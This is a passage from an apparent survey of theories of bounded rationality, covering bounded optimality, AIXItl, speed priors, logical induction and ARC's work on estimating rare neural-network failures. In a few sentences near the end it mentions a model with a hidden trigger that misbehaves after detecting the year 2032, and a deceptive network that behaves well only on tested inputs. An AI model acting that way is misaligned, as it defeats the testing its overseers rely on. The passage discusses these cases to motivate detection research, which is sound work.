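With this looser standard, one program can handle deadlines that the designer did not foresee. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8 and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. With the three rules above, it runs nothing, then $r_1$, then $r_1$ again, then $r_3$. On a machine four times faster, $r_1$ first finishes after 0.5 seconds and $r_3$ after 2.75. On the original machine, no program has an answer before 2 seconds, or a better answer than that of $r_1$ before 5, so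 the universal program on the faster machine is never behind. Its value is 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. A designer who knew the pattern of deadlines could get 0.58 from the faster machine, so not knowing the pattern lowers the value by only 0.03 in this case.

The factor of four comes from doubling twice. Suppose a rival has a good answer at time $T$. The first deadline on the list at or after $T$ comes before $2T$. Running every program up to and including the one for that deadline takes less than twice as long as the deadline, so less than $4T$ in all. A machine four times faster therefore finishes before $T$. If the programs on the list are only asymptotically optimal, the factor is four times the largest constant any of them needs.

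The universal program also needs a way to determine when to stop. This is easy if a signal marks the deadline. If each second of computation instead reduces utility by a fixed amount, the designer has to supply a level of quality at which the program should stop and act. This is Simon's aspiration level again, but now there is a rule for setting it, which is to use the quality that the best program for that time penalty would reach.

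### Approximating the ideal instead

One can accept all this and still hold that a real agent should come as close to the ideal as it can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes this view with an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. Someone with 140 logically independent beliefs cannot check every combination of truth values for consistency, because there are $2^{140}$ of them. On this view, consistency is still the right standard, and people who check more of their beliefs are better reasoners.

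Russell and Subramanian suspect that designs that would eventually reach the ideal answer are poor starting points for finding the best feasible program, though they say they have not proved it. A result from game theory supports them in one case. If two unbounded players repeat the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, both defect throughout. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that almost complete cooperation is possible if the players are simple machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. For example, a machine with fewer states than rounds cannot count to the last round, so it cannot wait until then to defect. These players do better than unbounded ones, and adding memory could make them worse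 off.

Hutter and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to make universal prediction and planning computable by imposing limits on them.

Hutter's version is AIXI*tl*, where $t$ limits computing time per cycle and $l$ limits program length. He first considered keeping AIXI's formula and deleting every hypothesis that was too long or too slow. The agent would still have to plan by working through every course of events up to its horizon, so he could show only that it would beat other brute-force planners, which is a weak result for a game like chess.

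AIXI*tl* therefore limits policies instead of hypotheses. Each candidate is a program of at most $l$ bits that outputs an action and an estimate of its own future reward in every cycle. AIXI*tl* runs all the candidates and takes the action with the highest estimate. A program that always printed a huge number would always be chosen, so AIXI*tl* admits only programs with a proof that their estimates never exceed their true expected reward under the universal prior. No program can calculate that reward exactly, but programs can approximate it from below, so provable underestimates exist. Before its first action, AIXI*tl* checks every string of $l_P$ bits for such a proof and keeps the programs for which it finds one. If one of these takes more than $t$ steps in a cycle, AIXI*tl* stops it and sets its estimate to zero.

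Hutter proves that AIXI*tl* does at least as well, measured by these estimates, as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. Each cycle takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ steps, and the initial search for proofs takes a further $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$. With $l = 100$, about a dozen characters of text, each cycle takes about $10^{30} \cdot t$ steps. Proofs are typically much longer than the programs they are about, and with $l_P = 1000$ the search would take about $10^{307}$ steps. Hutter judges that a direct implementation is possible at best in toy environments.

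Even without these problems, AIXI*tl* could pass over a good program because no short proof shows how good it is. It can also switch programs between cycles, so one program may have to carry on a plan that another began. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game.

Russell and Subramanian's universal program needs a machine 4 times faster than the programs it is compared with, and AIXI*tl* needs one about $2^l$ times faster. Most of this gap arises because Russell and Subramanian assume that the designer already has the best program for each deadline, while AIXI*tl* has to search for its programs itself, and its running time includes that search.

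Schmidhuber instead changed the prior. His speed prior, defined in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, gives little weight to hypotheses that take long to compute. All the outputs that cannot be computed within time $t$ share a total probability inversely proportional to $t$. The universal prior ignores running time, which can produce odd results. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher that nobody can break without factoring a very large number. A short program can find the factors by brute force, so AIXI treats the decoded message as a simple hypothesis, although no real computer could finish running the program.

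Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study this prior and a variant with a simpler formula:

$$S(x) = \sum_{p \,\to\, x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p, x)}$$

The sum runs over all programs $p$ that output the data $x$, $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program in bits, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps it takes. Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A 10-bit program that takes a million steps gets about a tenth of the weight of a 20-bit program that takes a hundred. Under the universal prior, the 10-bit program would get about a thousand times the weight of the 20-bit one.

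If a program generates a sequence in polynomial time, a predictor that uses either speed prior makes a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. But neither prior can be computed in polynomial time, even approximately. If one could, a polynomial-time program could calculate which bit the predictor assigns the lower probability and output that bit every time. The predictor would then be wrong at every step, which contradicts the error bound. The same argument, used earlier to show that no program can act exactly as AIXI does, applies to any predictor that succeeds on every sequence a polynomial-time program can generate.

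The known methods for computing Schmidhuber's prior take exponential time, and those for the variant take doubly exponential time. When the sequence is easy to generate, Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time. But the bound that Filan and colleagues prove contains a factor of $2^{2\ell}$ for a sequence generated by a program of $\ell$ bits, which is about $10^{60}$ for 100 bits. They prove that the variant predicts random sequences well, but have no such guarantee for Schmidhuber's prior. The variant, however, takes exponential time even on sequences that are easy to generate. A prior only supplies predictions, so an agent that used one would still have to plan, which is NP-hard where there are traps.

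### Bounded optimality as a basis for safety

Russell and Subramanian claim that a bounded-optimal system is desirable in reality, and expect little disagreement. Whether it is desirable depends on the utility function, which in their framework lies outside the agent and defines the designer's problem. Suppose the designer of the mail sorter gave a rejected letter the same score as a misdelivered one. The best program would then guess at every illegible address, since a guess might be right and a wrong guess would score no worse than a rejection. A faster machine would read more addresses but still guess at the rest.

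In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell describes a separate danger, that a very competent machine may have an objective whose solution people turn out not to want. He does not offer bounded optimality as an answer to it. He compares the danger to the story of King Midas and credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with a clear warning in 1960. According to his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the prevailing notion of intelligence in AI judged a machine by how well its behaviour was likely to serve its goals. Bounded optimality makes that standard attainable without changing where the goals come from.

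The best program may also be hard to understand. Russell and Subramanian concede that its details may be "rather arcane" and expect learning to play a large part in finding it. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who considered how a philosophy department should choose its PhD students and concluded that the best procedure might be neither elegant nor illuminating. A bounded-optimal program need not contain a utility function, so an overseer who inspected it to find its goal might see only a list of rules. AIXI's formula, by contrast, shows what AIXI maximises. Someone who knows only that a program is bounded-optimal knows that it scores well on average in the environments the designer listed, but not how it will behave in any others.

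Because the best program is opaque, Russell and Subramanian expect researchers to focus more on whether learning converges on it than on the program itself. This is reasonable for a science of intelligence but less reassuring for safety, because the program determines what the machine does.

The best program may also be impossible to find. If the designer does the search, the agent spends no time on it, but the designer's computation is limited too. John Binder showed in 1994 that even finding the best list of rules takes exponentially many questions in the worst case, whatever the method, if the designer can learn about the deadlines only by asking for their probabilities one at a time. For programs in general, Russell and Subramanian accept that strict bounded optimality is probably a difficult goal. Russell proposes starting with very restricted machines and environments, where the problem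 can be solved, and working up to more general ones. The asymptotic version of bounded optimality also helps, because a program qualifies if it would do as well as the best one when run on a machine that is faster by a constant factor.

Russell and Subramanian also prove that a designer can learn a nearly optimal program from experience. If each learned rule is within 0.01 of the best rule with the same running time, and the designer's estimate of each rule's quality is within 0.01 of the truth, then the resulting program will very likely be within 0.03 of the best. For suitably simple kinds of rule, this takes only a polynomial number of trials. But the proof assumes that the environment resets after every action, to a state drawn from the same distribution each time, so it does not cover traps, where a mistake is permanent. It also assumes that the designer does the learning, rather than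 the agent. They expect that an agent that learns for itself, and whose program is too small for everything it will meet, may have no stable best program and may have to keep rewriting itself.

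## Probabilities for mathematical facts not yet worked out

A bounded agent often has to act before it finishes calculating, so it needs a way to handle logical uncertainty. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π. The digit is fixed, but nobody has the computing power to find it, so a sensible person assigns each possible value a probability of about 10 per cent.

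Mathematicians often judge how likely a statement is to be true before they have worked it out. If they have not yet tested a particular number of about a hundred digits, they can put the chance that it is prime at about 1 in 230, because about 1 in 230 numbers of that size are prime. They make similar judgements about conjectures that no one has yet proved or refuted.

### Why probability theory demands certainty

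In ordinary probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues apply this rule to a digit of π in *Logical Induction* (2016). Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. This follows from the axioms of arithmetic alone, so it also follows from 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. The same is true of everything else the axioms imply, so the reasoner can be unsure only of statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

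The usual argument for the rules of probability is that if someone's probabilities break the rules, and they will bet at the matching odds, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. Someone who gives each possible digit a probability of 10 per cent will pay 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the $10^{100}$th digit is a 7. If a bookmaker has somehow computed the digit and found a 3, the ticket is certain to lose. The bookmaker only needs to have calculated further than the customer, so by this argument it is irrational to leave any calculation unfinished.

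No computer could meet this standard either. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can calculate probabilities that obey the rules and give every theorem of arithmetic probability 1. If a program could, someone could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and, for each one, accept either it or its negation, whichever the program first found to have a positive probability together with everything accepted so far. This would produce a computable and consistent set of answers to every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

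Mercier and colleagues can construct only a limit-computable assignment. They consider this useless to finite reasoners, who cannot tell when its approximations have settled, and they leave open how to define computable probabilities that incorporate logical facts over time. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues had published ten years earlier, is one way to do it. Its probabilities are computable on every day but obey the rules exactly only in the limit.

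### Prices and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting argument but limit the bookmaker's computing power. They imagine a market that opens every day, forever. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. On day $n$, for example, the list might hold every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most $n$ characters. The reasoner sets a price for shares in each statement. A share is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the reasoner's probability for the statement, so 10 cents means 10 per cent. The reasoner must buy or sell any number of shares at these prices.

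The bookmaker is replaced by traders, which are programs that take all the prices so far as input and place orders to buy or sell. A trader is efficiently computable if it can work out its strategy for day $n$ in a number of steps polynomial in $n$. The size of each order must vary continuously with the prices, so a trader cannot jump from buying to selling as a price passes 50 cents.

Some shares take a very long time to pay out, and a share in a statement that the axioms do not settle never does. The definition therefore values a trader's holdings in many possible worlds. A world assigns true or false to every statement, and it counts as long as simple logic, applied to the list of proved statements, has not ruled it out. A trader exploits the market if its net worth in these worlds never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices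 no efficiently computable trader exploits.

A trader can profit under this definition without knowing which statements are true. Suppose it buys 10 shares in one statement at 20 cents each and 10 shares in another at 30 cents each, for a total of 5 dollars. If the theorem prover later shows that at least one of the two statements is true, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars, even if nobody learns which one is true.

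### Betting on a pattern

Suppose a slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 for every input number, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this in general. Running the program on any particular number still gives a proof in Peano arithmetic for that number. Let statement $n$ be "given the number $n$, the program prints 0, 1 or 2". This statement is quick to write down, but suppose its proof reaches the list only on day $10n$.

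Now suppose the reasoner always prices statement $n$ at 40 cents on day $n$. A trader buys one share in statement 1 and waits. On day 10 the proof arrives, the share is worth a dollar, and the trader is 60 cents ahead. It then buys a share in statement 10, whose proof arrives on day 100, then one in statement 100, and so on. The trader exploits the market because it is never more than 40 cents down and each round adds 60 cents, so its gains grow without limit.

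The trader has to wait for each proof before buying again. If it bought a share every day, then by day $n$ it would hold about $n/10$ shares in proved statements, with a profit of 60 cents on each, and $9n/10$ shares in unproved statements, which cost 40 cents each. In a world where all the unproved statements are false, it would be down $30n$ cents. Its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market, even though every share will pay out.

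In the proof by Garrabrant and colleagues, the trader never holds more than one unproved share in total, and its orders change smoothly with the price. With a margin of 50 cents, it buys its full allowance if the price is 50 cents or less and nothing if the price is 75 cents or more. At 60 cents it buys six-tenths of its allowance. Because it always pays less than 75 cents, it makes at least 25 cents per share. If the price of statement $n$ on day $n$ fell below 50 cents infinitely often, this trader would exploit the market. A logical inductor must therefore keep the price above 50 cents from some day on. A similar trader with a smaller margin eventually forces the price above 99 cents, and so the price approaches a dollar.

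The reasoner has then learned the pattern from its instances and is confident of each new statement long before the theorem prover reaches it. The argument still holds if the proofs arrive on day $2^n$ or later. It also holds if the reasoner considers statement $n^2$ on day $n$, rather than taking one new statement a day.

The trader needs no reason to expect the pattern to continue. Many other traders bet on patterns that fail, and they lose money. The criterion applies to every efficient trader, including those whose pattern happens to hold.

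### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. Their algorithm combines all the efficient traders into a single trading firm and then sets prices at which the firm can make almost no profit.

The algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, which gives it every efficient trader, and on day $n$ the firm uses the first $n$ of them. It runs copies of each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on. Each copy scales down any order that could take its losses past its budget. The copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ gets a weight of $2^{-k-b}$, and with these weights the firm can never lose more than 2 dollars altogether:

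$$\sum_{k \geq 1} \sum_{b \geq 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2$$

If some trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, so it would also exploit the market. The algorithm therefore only has to keep the firm from exploiting the market.

The algorithm's prices are based on a hypothetical adjustment that raises the price of everything the firm would buy and lowers the price of everything it would sell. The firm's orders vary continuously with prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm can trade only by buying at a dollar or selling at nothing, and neither can make a profit. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices so close to these that the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$ in any world,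 which adds up to no more than a dollar over all time.

Requiring traders' orders to vary continuously with price also avoids a paradox. Consider the statement "the price of this statement on day $n$ is below 50 cents". At a price of 40 cents the statement is true and a share is worth a dollar, but at 60 cents it is false and a share is worthless. If traders could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or above, no price would balance their orders. Continuous orders guarantee that a balancing price exists. For a series of statements like this one, a logical inductor's prices approach 50 cents so closely that efficient traders cannot tell whether a given price will be below 50 cents.

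### What follows from the criterion

The criterion only rules out exploitation, but Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from it. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would grow rich if the property failed.

| Property of the prices | How a trader would profit if it failed |
|---|---|
| The price of each statement converges | Buy when the price is low, sell when it is high, and repeat for ever |
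| In the limit, theorems cost a dollar and the other rules of probability hold | Keep buying a proved theorem for less than a dollar |
| If exactly one of several statements is true, their prices come to add up to a dollar | Buy one share of each when the total is too low, and sell one of each when it is too high |
| A statement that the axioms do not settle never sinks towards zero | Buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on, which costs a dollar at most for an unlimited number of shares |

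The prices are also calibrated. In an efficiently generated series of statements, each of which the axioms settle, some will be priced at about 80 cents on their day. If the proportion of true statements among these converges, it converges to about 80 per cent. The proportion may not converge. For example, the statements might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and for each block a digit of π too distant to compute might decide whether all its statements are true or all are false. The right price for each statement is 50 cents, but after a long block of true statements, well over half of the statements so far are true. In such cases Garrabrant and colleagues can prove only that the proportion keeps returning to match the prices.

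How well a logical inductor can predict a digit of π depends on the digit's position. A program can compute the $n$th digit in a number of steps polynomial in $n$, so some efficient traders can compute it on day $n$, and a logical inductor learns to predict it too. Garrabrant and colleagues use positions that grow enormously faster than $n$, but position $10^n$ illustrates the point. Suppose that one in ten of these digits is a 7 and that no efficient trader can pick out days on which 7s are more or less common than that. Then the price of "digit $10^n$ is a 7" on day $n$ approaches 10 cents. The sensible person's answer is therefore right for a reasoner with these limits if the digits are that hard to predict.

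A logical inductor can learn from observations as well as from proofs. If the language contains symbols for observations that the axioms don't mention, the limiting prices assign every finite series of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the universal prior assigns it.

### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A logical inductor is a computable procedure, so statements about its own prices are ordinary mathematical statements, and it assigns prices to them too. If the price of a statement on day $n$ is clearly above 70 cents, then the price of "that price is above 70 cents" on the same day is near a dollar when $n$ is large enough.

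The inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. Even if it considers a statement unlikely today, the probability it gives the statement, given that its price will be above 95 cents on some later day, comes to be at least about 95 per cent. Today's price also comes to match the price it expects to set later, so it stops predicting that it will change its mind in a particular direction. This matters for agents that modify themselves or build successors, because formal proof cannot supply the same trust. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it is free of contradictions, let alone that everything it proves is true.

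This trust has a reasonable exception. A statement can be about its own later price, for example that the price will be below 50 cents. If the inductor supposes that the price will be exactly 50 cents, it should conclude that the statement is false. The theorem allows for this by using a slightly blurred threshold instead of an exact one.

Trust in the axioms is more limited. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic assigns a probability approaching 1, as $n$ grows, to the claim that no proof of up to $f(n)$ symbols reaches a contradiction. But its probability for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" converges to a value below 1, because the axioms do not settle that statement. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method that obeys the rules of probability in the limit can become certain of every general claim for which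 it sees more and more instances and no exception, though one might want this.

### Guarantees without a date

All these properties describe what happens eventually. A logical inductor with every price set to zero on day 23 is still a logical inductor, because the criterion allows any finite number of bad days. The prices could be worthless for the first trillion days, so the criterion alone gives no assurance to an agent that has to act tomorrow. Learning theorists usually ask for a bound on regret after a given number of steps, which the criterion does not provide. Other researchers have instead tried estimators with explicit time limits.

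It is also impossible to calculate, in general, how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any statement and any margin, such as 1 cent, and name a day from which the price would stay within that margin of a dollar if the statement were a theorem. The price of a statement that is not a theorem settles below a dollar, so for a small enough margin, the price would be outside the margin on some later day. Someone could then search for such a day, using smaller and smaller margins, while also searching for a proof. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would show whether the statement is a theorem. No program can determine this for every statement of arithmetic, so no program can name the day either.

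The running time is enormous because the algorithm finds its prices by brute force. If the firm traded in only 50 statements, and prices in whole cents were accurate enough, the algorithm would have about $10^{100}$ sets of prices to search and might have to check each one in up to $2^{50}$ worlds. Like AIXI*tl*, a logical inductor has to be much more powerful than the programs it competes with. The criterion gives no protection against a trader as powerful as the inductor. A trader with enough time to compute digit $10^n$ on day $n$ could buy shares at 10 cents only when the digit was a 7.

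Garrabrant and colleagues concede most of this, and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it with Solomonoff's universal prior, which nobody can compute. Many practical methods share the prior's basic approach of consulting a range of predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will also lead to useful algorithms. Unlike the prior, logical induction does not require its experts to predict anything. If a statement and its negation together cost 90 cents, a trader can correct the prices without interpreting the statement.

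Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) also admit in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the work, that their inductor's way of updating its beliefs is not very transparent. Each probability is a price found by searching over the orders of many traders, so a human supervisor who wanted to know why a statement had become likely would have no chain of reasoning to check.

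Logical induction was still a standard reference ten years after it appeared. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to how an agent should predict another program before proving anything about it. The agent can assign a probability to the statement "that program will cooperate" and revise it as proofs become available.

A logical inductor only assigns probabilities, though. It does not decide what to think about or choose actions, but a later relative of logical induction does choose actions. If someone offers an agent a bet on a distant digit of π, the agent can use a logical inductor to find that 10 cents is a fair price, but not to decide whether to spend another hour calculating first.

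In the discussion below Yuan's essay, the philosopher David Corfield objected that this leaves out one of the most interesting questions, which is what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture. He thought much of the answer lay in analogies between different parts of mathematics. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that an inductor will pick up an analogy if an efficient program can write it out as two series of statements that are usually true or false together. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies take this form. Benson-Tilsen then argued more generally that if mathematicians' creative leaps come from a procedure an efficient program could carry out, some trader uses that procedure, so the prices must eventually become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' guesses.

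## Estimates made within a fixed computing budget

A logical inductor's probabilities eventually become reliable, but nobody can calculate when. A theory of estimates can instead set a limit on computing time and define the best guess that any program could make within it. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016), titled "Optimal Predictors" in an early draft, defines such a guess for whole classes of mathematical questions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a more specific aim, which is to estimate how often a particular neural network will misbehave.

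### A bet on a number plate

Kosoy and Appel begin with a car whose number plate reads 7614829. A friend bets that the number is composite and offers odds of 10 to 1. The bet is worth taking if the number has more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9 per cent) of being prime.

About 6.3 per cent of numbers of this size are prime, so the bet is bad on the base rate alone. But mental arithmetic is enough to show that the number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Only 4 in 15 numbers are divisible by none of the three, and these include every prime of this size, so the chance that the number is prime rises to 15/4 × 6.3, or about 24 per cent. (Kosoy and Appel round the base rate down and get 22 per cent.) The bet is now a good one, although it loses, because the number is 271 × 28,099.

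Ways of guessing can be compared by the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth, over all numbers of about this size. The truth counts as 1 if the number is prime and 0 if it is composite.

| Method | Estimate that a number is prime | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always say one half | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Use the base rate | 0.063 | 0.059 |
| Divide by 2, 3 and 5 first | 0.24 if it passes, otherwise 0 | 0.048 |
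| Run a full primality test | 1 or 0 | 0 |

Squared error is a suitable score because the constant guess that minimises it is the true average, so exaggerating never helps.

### The definition

A problem in this theory consists of a function $f$, which gives the right answer to each question, and a probability distribution $D_k$ over the questions of each size $k$. An efficient procedure $P$ is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other efficient procedure $Q$,

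$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k}\big[(P(x) - f(x))^2\big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k}\big[(Q(x) - f(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(k)$$

The error term $\varepsilon(k)$ may differ between rivals, but it must shrink as $k$ grows. Without the error term, the definition would be too strict, because a rival can always store the answers to some finite list of questions. In the strictest version, $\varepsilon(k)$ shrinks faster than $1/k^d$ for every $d$.

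Kosoy and Appel concede that the number plate is not a proper example, because primality can be tested in polynomial time, so the optimal estimate for large numbers is close to 0 or 1. Their proper example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose someone picks a random string of bits, keeps it secret, and publishes the function's output for it together with a random list of positions. The question is whether the secret string has an odd number of 1s in those positions. If no two secrets have the same output, the published information determines the answer. But no efficient program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin, so the constant estimate 1/2 is optimal. It would stop being optimal if someone found a fast way to reverse the function. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though most of cryptography relies on them.

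Optimal estimators obey approximate versions of the usual rules of probability. They are calibrated, so among the questions to which an estimator assigns between 70 and 80 per cent, the proportion with the answer "yes" approaches that range, unless such questions are very rare. Estimates for two mutually exclusive events add up to an estimate that one of them occurs. For questions that are independent in a suitable sense, the estimates multiply. If two people each publish a puzzle like the one above, the right estimate that both answers are "yes" is 1/4.

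The errors are also unpredictable. Suppose an efficient adversary sees each question and the estimate, and bets on whether the estimate is too high or too low. Kosoy and Appel prove that the adversary's average winnings shrink towards zero, although in some cases the proof needs a looser error term.

### When an optimal estimator exists

Many of these results allow the procedures an advice string, which is extra text that depends on the size of the question but not on the particular question. The string may take a great deal of computation to produce, or may even be uncomputable. One can think of it as the result of a long calculation finished before the questions arrived.

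Every problem has an optimal estimator of some kind if the estimator is given a short advice string. The construction is almost trivial, because the advice is the best program of the permitted length for the time available.

A second theorem shows that the advice is unnecessary if an efficient program can generate questions together with their answers. For instance, multiplying two primes gives a factoring question with a known answer. The estimator tests every short program on a batch of these examples and uses the one with the smallest squared error. If each program may run for $2^{20}$ steps, about a million, the estimator tests about two million programs on 800 examples each. That takes more than $10^{15}$ steps, even though no program is longer than 20 bits, less than three characters of text.

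Both theorems also allow an error that shrinks slowly. For questions of a fixed size, it can be as large as $1/\log_2 t$ after $t$ steps of computation, which is about 0.05 at a million steps and does not fall to 0.01 until $2^{100}$ steps.

Some problems have no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose all questions of the same size have the same answer, either 0 or 1, but no efficient program can find it. At each size, either the program that always outputs 0 or the one that always outputs 1 is exactly right. An optimal estimator would have to do almost as well as both, so it would have to be almost exactly right at every size, which no efficient program can be.

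The definition's greatest weakness for safety may be that it concerns averages. Suppose an AI system fails on one input in a billion and no efficient test can pick out these inputs. The estimate $10^{-9}$ has a smaller mean squared error than the estimate 0, but only by $10^{-18}$, which is far smaller than any realistic error term. Kosoy and Appel show that an estimator remains optimal on a subset of questions that an efficient test picks out. But the permitted error grows in inverse proportion to the size of the subset, so for a subset of one question in a billion it is a billion times larger.

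### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often estimate a quantity long before they can prove anything about it, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts from this habit. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the example of estimating what proportion of the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. With no reason to expect a bias, one can presume that each number is as likely to have an even count as an odd one, and that the answer for one number is no guide to the answer for another. If so, the proportion should be within a few thousandths of a per cent of one half, like the proportion of heads in a billion coin tosses.

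The presumption of independence means treating quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think they are related. It supports the estimate that about half of all whole numbers have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. A reason can overturn the presumption, as with perfect squares, which all have an even number of prime factors because each prime appears an even number of times. Without such a reason, the estimate is reasonable even before anyone proves it. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, implies that any imbalance between even and odd counts shrinks about as fast as it would with coin tosses.

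In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether a general algorithm could make estimates of this kind. Such an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess. The arguments could be much weaker than proofs.

Proof is too strict a standard for most neural networks. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 numbers, each of which is +1 or −1. If the signs are unrelated, the total is nearly always within a few hundred of zero. To prove that it is, someone would have to rule out every way the signs could line up. Without that proof, the only certain limit is 10,000. The limits for the next layer are calculated from that one, and after several layers they are too wide to be useful. A network might therefore be safe even if no proof of its safety is short enough to find.

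Without proof as the standard, it is hard to say what makes an estimator good. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in 2024, proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it predicts that its estimate is 5 too low, it should already have added the 5. Kosoy and Appel's estimators have a similar property, but only on average over a stated distribution of questions. ARC wanted it for every quantity and every set of arguments, but its researchers had difficulty determining whether a given estimator met the requirement. They also tried requiring an average error of zero over a distribution of quantities, but ran into barriers to building such an estimator on two test problems.

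### Competing with random sampling

*Competing with sampling* sets out a more concrete test, which the Alignment Research Center has used since 2025. An estimator should be at least as accurate as random sampling that takes the same computing time. Sampling means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results, and it works well for common behaviour but fails for rare behaviour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), which defines the problem of low probability estimation, points out that if a probability is far below $1/n$, the average of $n$ samples is almost always 0, whether the true figure is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

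If a network fails on one input in a billion, a tester needs about a billion samples to expect one failure, and even then there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. A system that answers a billion requests a day would fail about once a day. The failure can also become more common after testing. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

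ARC hopes to do better by using the network's structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while seeing a catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$. But if the analysis were wrong and the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

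ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that for every kind of network, some estimator satisfies

$$(\text{estimate} - \mu)^2 \;\leq\; \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

on average over a range of related questions. Here $\mu$ is the network's true average output, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its output, and $N$ is the number of samples that would take the same time. The right-hand side is the expected squared error of sampling. Besides the network, the estimator receives an explanation, which is a formal description of the network's structure that may be as long as the network itself and need not make sense to people. ARC asks about a range of questions because the explanation for a single question could just contain the answer.

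The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the main rule is never to assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose 100 of the billion numbers above are checked and 60 have an even number of prime factors. A sampler would estimate 60 per cent for the whole set. A mechanistic estimator would count the extra ten but still treat the rest as evenly split, so its estimate would rise by only about one part in a hundred million. The rule exists because a deceptive network might behave well on exactly the inputs that people test.

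Matching sampling would not be enough for safety. With a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ and time for a million samples, the formula allows an error of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, thirty times the failure probability itself. An estimator that always returned 0 would meet this standard. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. The safety case depends on this expectation, which nobody has proved.

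### Results so far

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained networks with random weights. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. Their method starts from the known distribution of inputs and approximates statistics for each layer in turn: the average value of each neuron, how pairs of neurons vary together, and similar quantities for groups of three or four. It ignores larger groups, in effect assuming that they have no joint pattern of their own.

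Wu and colleagues prove that this method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, for networks of fixed depth and under some conditions on the fixed function and the precision. In experiments at width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to fall behind when they tracked groups of four.

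The method also worked for rare events. With a computing budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, its typical error was under 30 per cent for events with probabilities of about two in a million. Sampling with the same budget would miss such an event 99 times out of 100. The method continued to outperform the others for probabilities down to almost two in a hundred million.

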